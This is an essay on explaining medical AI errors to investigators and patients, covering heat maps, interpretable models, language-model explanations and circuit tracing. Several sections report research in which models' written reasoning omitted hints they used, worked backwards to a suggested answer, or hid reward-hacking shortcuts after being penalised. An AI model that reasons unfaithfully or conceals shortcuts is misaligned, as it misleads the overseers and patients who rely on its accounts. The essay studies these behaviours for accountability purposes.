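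The best evidence for heat maps is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of AI. Those who also saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps hardly helped to separate right outputs from wrong ones, but their automatic measure registered only how much of the colour fell on the chest, whereas a radiologist can judge whether there is a lesion at the highlighted spot. Heat maps may therefore help experts even if they are poor at flagging errors automatically.

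Other findings are less favourable. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite work in which explanations increased automation bias. They suggest remedies such as having users record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and call for more research into when explanations help. They do not claim to have solved the problem of opacity.

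Nearly all the benefits they describe occur during care. They also observe that a good justification need not be the actual reason for a decision. For example, a manager who rejects a proposal for selfish reasons may still truthfully cite a tight budget. A doctor deciding whether to act on a score may need only a good justification. But a patient asking why nobody treated her for six hours wants the actual reason, and would be right to feel deceived if she later learned she had been given a substitute. The defence is therefore convincing for the doctor's purpose but does not extend to disclosure.

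### Models that are interpretable by design

Hatherley and colleagues quote Cynthia Rudin's objection that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. She proposes using a model that people can read instead. A points score for sepsis might start at 10, subtract 8 for a normal heart rate and add 4 for confusion, giving the patient a 6 (invented numbers). The sum that produces the score also explains it, so a vendor has no choice of explanation method or comparison group to exploit.

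*Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* uses an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input's effect on the risk, so staff can look up how any heart rate affects the score. The study compared it with a conventional model explained with SHAP. The conventional model had the numerically highest accuracy on the hospital's held-out patients, so making the model readable may have slightly reduced its accuracy.

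The main advantage of a readable model may be that someone can find a flaw before it harms anyone. A readable model would still have missed the woman with sepsis, because it would have had no more information about her beta-blocker than the opaque one did. But a doctor reviewing it before the hospital bought it could have seen that a normal heart rate lowered the score sharply, and asked what would happen to people on drugs that slow the heart.

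Images are harder to explain because a single pixel means little by itself. Six of the 14 mammography studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed nevertheless used designs intended to be interpretable. One of them, AsymMirai, approximates the short-term predictions of Mirai, a complex cancer-risk model, by measuring local differences between the left and right breasts. A radiologist can look at where the breasts differ and decide whether the difference is real. But Pesapane and colleagues found that some claims of interpretability rest on a network's "attention" to part of an image, often without rigorous tests of whether that attention reflects how the network reached its prediction. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate in a dispute but knew of no research on the question.

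### Engineers, clinicians and harmed patients

Much of the disagreement about these tools comes from judging them for different uses. An engineer looking for a fault can examine thousands of outputs, follow up anything odd and easily discard false leads. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful for this kind of debugging. A clinician has one patient and little time, and needs to know whether to trust the output. Evidence that explanations help with this is mixed and surprisingly limited. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models, found that 64 studies used explanation methods, mostly to rank what mattered across all patients. Few of these studies connected the explanations to treatment decisions or to how clinicians behaved.

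A harmed patient instead needs a true account of one past event, from people who may have reasons to distort it. None of these studies gave an explanation to patients harmed by the output, or to bereaved families, and asked whether they understood it, believed it or found it helpful. The nearest evidence comes from clinicians who rated charts and volunteers who judged a dog-breed classifier.

Until someone runs such a study, hospitals would do best to use these tools in the investigation but not in the disclosure meeting. An attribution of minus 11 for heart rate gives investigators a reason to rerun the case with a faster pulse. If the alert then sounds, the doctor can tell the patient what the investigators changed and what happened. This meets part of Ibrahim and Hudson's demand for the main features behind an output. The patient can understand the result without learning what a Shapley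 value is, and an expert acting for her can repeat the test.

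## Tests of explanations from language models

Unlike risk scores and image readers, a language model can reply in fluent sentences when someone asks why it gave an answer. The reply is new text and may not describe how the model produced the original answer. After a chatbot or an AI scribe harms someone, staff may still be tempted to ask it for the reason and pass the reply on to the patient.

Investigators can also read the working that reasoning models write out before they answer, which dates from the time of the error, and researchers can trace the calculations inside a model that led to a particular word.

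A hospital needs very little access to ask a model a question, although many scribes have nowhere to type one. It can read the model's working only if the vendor has kept it and hands it over. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, customers receive an encrypted record of the model's reasoning state, which they cannot read, and an optional summary. Tracing requires the model's learned weights, which the largest developers keep secret. A scribe company that rents its model from one of those developers does not have the weights either. A hospital that runs an openly published model on its own computers has the weights, but would still need specialists to do the tracing.

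### Asking the model why

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of a sum with how it had done the sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, the method children learn at school.

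Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculation and found that the model had used a different method. One part of the model estimated that the total was near 92. Another part worked out the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add separately, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

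A scribe's explanation of a missing word would have the same weakness. A person might write "I misread the transcript," so a model trained on people's writing could produce that sentence whether or not it was true. Models can also deny an influence on their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models stated they saw no hints in a question while using a hint to answer it.

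In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues tested models' explanations of their answers to medical questions. They changed individual facts in each question to see which ones affected the model's answer, then compared those with the facts its explanation presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered. Their method is a form of replay, so a hospital that can rerun a chatbot on altered questions does not need to rely on the chatbot's own explanation.

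### Reasoning written before the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that the reasoning a model writes before answering can leave out the main influence on its answer. Such reasoning ought to be better evidence than a later explanation, because the model uses it to produce the answer. In their tests, they gave models example questions whose correct option was always "(A)", then asked a new question. The models often switched to "(A)" and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern.

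Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this work to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. For hints that presented the answer as improperly obtained information, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

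At these rates, an investigator can conclude little when the reasoning does not mention something. Suppose a doctor typed a suspected diagnosis into a chatbot, and the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that this swayed the answer. If the model mentions such influences 25% of the time when they affect its answer, and never when they don't, finding no mention lowers that probability only to 43%. A mention would be much stronger evidence. The 50% starting figure is invented, and the test questions were not real consultations.

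Other tests give very different rates. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that this test used only one kind of hint. It also cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Investigators mostly look at errors, so they may see a rate closer to the one for harmful hints, but one model's behaviour on puzzles is weak evidence for this.

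Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary test questions instead and looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposite questions and supporting it with different arguments. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point, since an account can be incomplete without being false, as when a doctor's note leaves out most of what the doctor noticed. But an account that omits the cause of an error is of little use to an investigator looking for that cause, even if everything in it is true.

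Investigators can test whether the written reasoning affected the answer. They can cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it, and then check whether the answer changes, as in earlier research on Claude models described in *Lie to Me*. If a chatbot gives the same wrong advice whatever its reasoning contains, the reasoning probably did not produce the advice. Investigators should also ask for the reasoning rather than rely on the reply the user saw, because the two can differ, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports for openly published models.

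### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

The reliability of written reasoning also depends on how the developer trained the model. In October 2026 Google disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google reports the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

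This was a small training run and not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions.

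*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A medical vendor could cause the same problem with better intentions, by rewarding a model for reasoning that doctors find professional and reassuring. The model's logs would be pleasant to read but less informative after an injury. Before buying a model, hospitals could ask whether any part of its training graded the written reasoning.

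### How an attribution graph works

Lindsey and colleagues discovered the model's real method of addition with an attribution graph, a map of the steps inside a model that lead from one input to one word of output. A language model contains neurons, small units that process information about each word or word fragment, and attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to read. The researchers therefore begin by training a substitute, described in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing*, that approximates what the neurons do using different units called features. The substitute has 30 million features, and each is active only occasionally, often for something a person can label, such as "Texas".

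The substitute model is imperfect, so the researchers add a correction wherever its values differ from the original model's. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size indicates how much the graph leaves unexplained. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model.

Next, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the chosen word. They discard weak connections and group similar features by hand. In one example, the model completed the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

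The graph describes the substitute model, so at this stage it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change the supposed cause in the original model and check for the predicted effect, as in a replay. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, the model gave the predicted answer, "Sacramento".

In one of the medical cases the researchers tested, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Its internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the other possibility it had represented, a gallbladder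 or bile duct problem.

A second medical trace was less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good question. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed one heart condition against another or had only associated heart trouble with chest pain. These were textbook cases with sensible answers, and are probably easier to trace than a muddled consultation that ended in an error.

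### How often tracing gives a useful account

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model did. A trained person can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, plus time for checks, so the work would be practical after a serious injury. The greater difficulty is that a hospital could not know in advance whether the graphs would give insight into its case.

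When tracing does work, it can expose false reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, and told it that a person had got the answer 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to a cosine value that would give that result. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to fit. This last check needs no access to the model's internals, so a hospital could use it to see whether a chatbot's reasoning simply follows a doctor's suggestion.

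People can also find meaning in a trace that has none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that several interpretability methods, including feature attribution, can similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A trace offered as evidence after an injury should therefore come with the result of an intervention that could have contradicted it, and preferably with a rival explanation tested in the same way.

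### Whether single neurons are readable

Some researchers now think the substitute may be unnecessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 paper by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons make sense by themselves. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. From preliminary audits of one open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and accepts that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

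In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a second open model. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart two similar clinical notes.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a related conclusion by examining what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, so it has the same effect on two seemingly unrelated questions. Neurons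 added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

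These studies describe neurons in general. To explain an incident, someone would have to find the combination of neurons that produced the harmful words for the patient, then change those neurons and see whether the words changed. The closest work is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, in which neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours that models had acquired through extra training for the experiment. Using neurons has a practical advantage because nobody has to train a substitute for them first, but an investigator would still need the model's weights.

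### Errors with a verified internal cause

None of the investigations described earlier is known to have relied on tracing a model's internals. Engineers could explain ChatGPT's flattery, Claude's worsened answers and the effect of Google's misplaced penalty without working out how a model produced any one answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one naturally occurring error in a released model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he had not written. The model contains features that favour declining to answer, and these are active by default. Features for familiar names and topics suppress them. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "familiar" features, which seems to have been enough for the model to name a paper without having a correct one to give.

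The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing the "familiar" features, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. This showed that the features contributed to this false answer, but not that the same mechanism causes other invented answers. In related experiments, the researchers had to intervene quite strongly to get interesting effects, which suggests they had found only part of the cause. They also chose the question themselves, and nobody was harmed. A chatbot might invent a dose for a well-known drug for the same reason, but that error would need its own trace and test.

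### A scribe that drops a negation

The English patient whose scribe left out the word "null" shows how much ordinary records could explain. Suppose, in an invented version of the case, that a doctor reads the result "null demyelination" aloud. The software turns the speech into a transcript, a language model drafts the note from the transcript, and the doctor checks and signs it. If the practice has kept a copy at each stage, staff can find the error by comparing them:

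| "Null" in the recording | In the transcript | In the draft | In the signed note | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | Speech recognition missed the word |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The language model omitted it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Someone deleted it while editing |
| No | No | No | No | The doctor did not say it |

The edit history can also show how long the draft was open before the doctor signed it. Eleven seconds would suggest that the doctor hardly read it, which is a sign of automation bias and something the patient would want to know.

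If the language model omitted the word, investigators can run the same version on the transcript 1,000 times, then replace "null" with "no" and run it another 1,000 times. If the negation disappears 40 times with "null" and twice with "no" (invented figures), the unusual wording makes the error much more likely. The vendor can then search its stored transcripts for "null" and check whether the corresponding notes kept the negation, to identify other patients with a false diagnosis.

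Internal tracing might also show the reason. Programmers use "null" for an empty field, so the model may have treated the word as missing data, and a trace could support or rule out that guess. Knowing the reason would help the vendor's engineers identify other words that might be at risk.

Attribution graphs are hard to apply to a missing word because they trace the influences on a word that the model produced. Lindsey and colleagues describe a general shortcoming of this kind, that their graphs do not explain why a feature failed to activate. The model also needs attention to carry "null" from the transcript to the note, but the original graphs take attention patterns as given. A later article on Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for this kind of research, adds a way to trace attention but describes its case studies as first attempts. If the speech recognition missed the word, tracing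 the language model would not reveal the cause.

With the ordinary records alone, the doctor could tell the patient:

> "The recording and the transcript both have the word 'null', which means the test found no nerve damage. The program left the word out when it drafted your note, and I signed the note without reading it properly. I'm sorry. The program sometimes drops that word, and we don't know exactly why. We have corrected your record, and the company is checking other patients' notes for the same mistake."

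If a trace succeeded, the doctor could replace "we don't know exactly why" with a reason. The rest of the account would stay the same, and the patient could have heard it without waiting for the trace.
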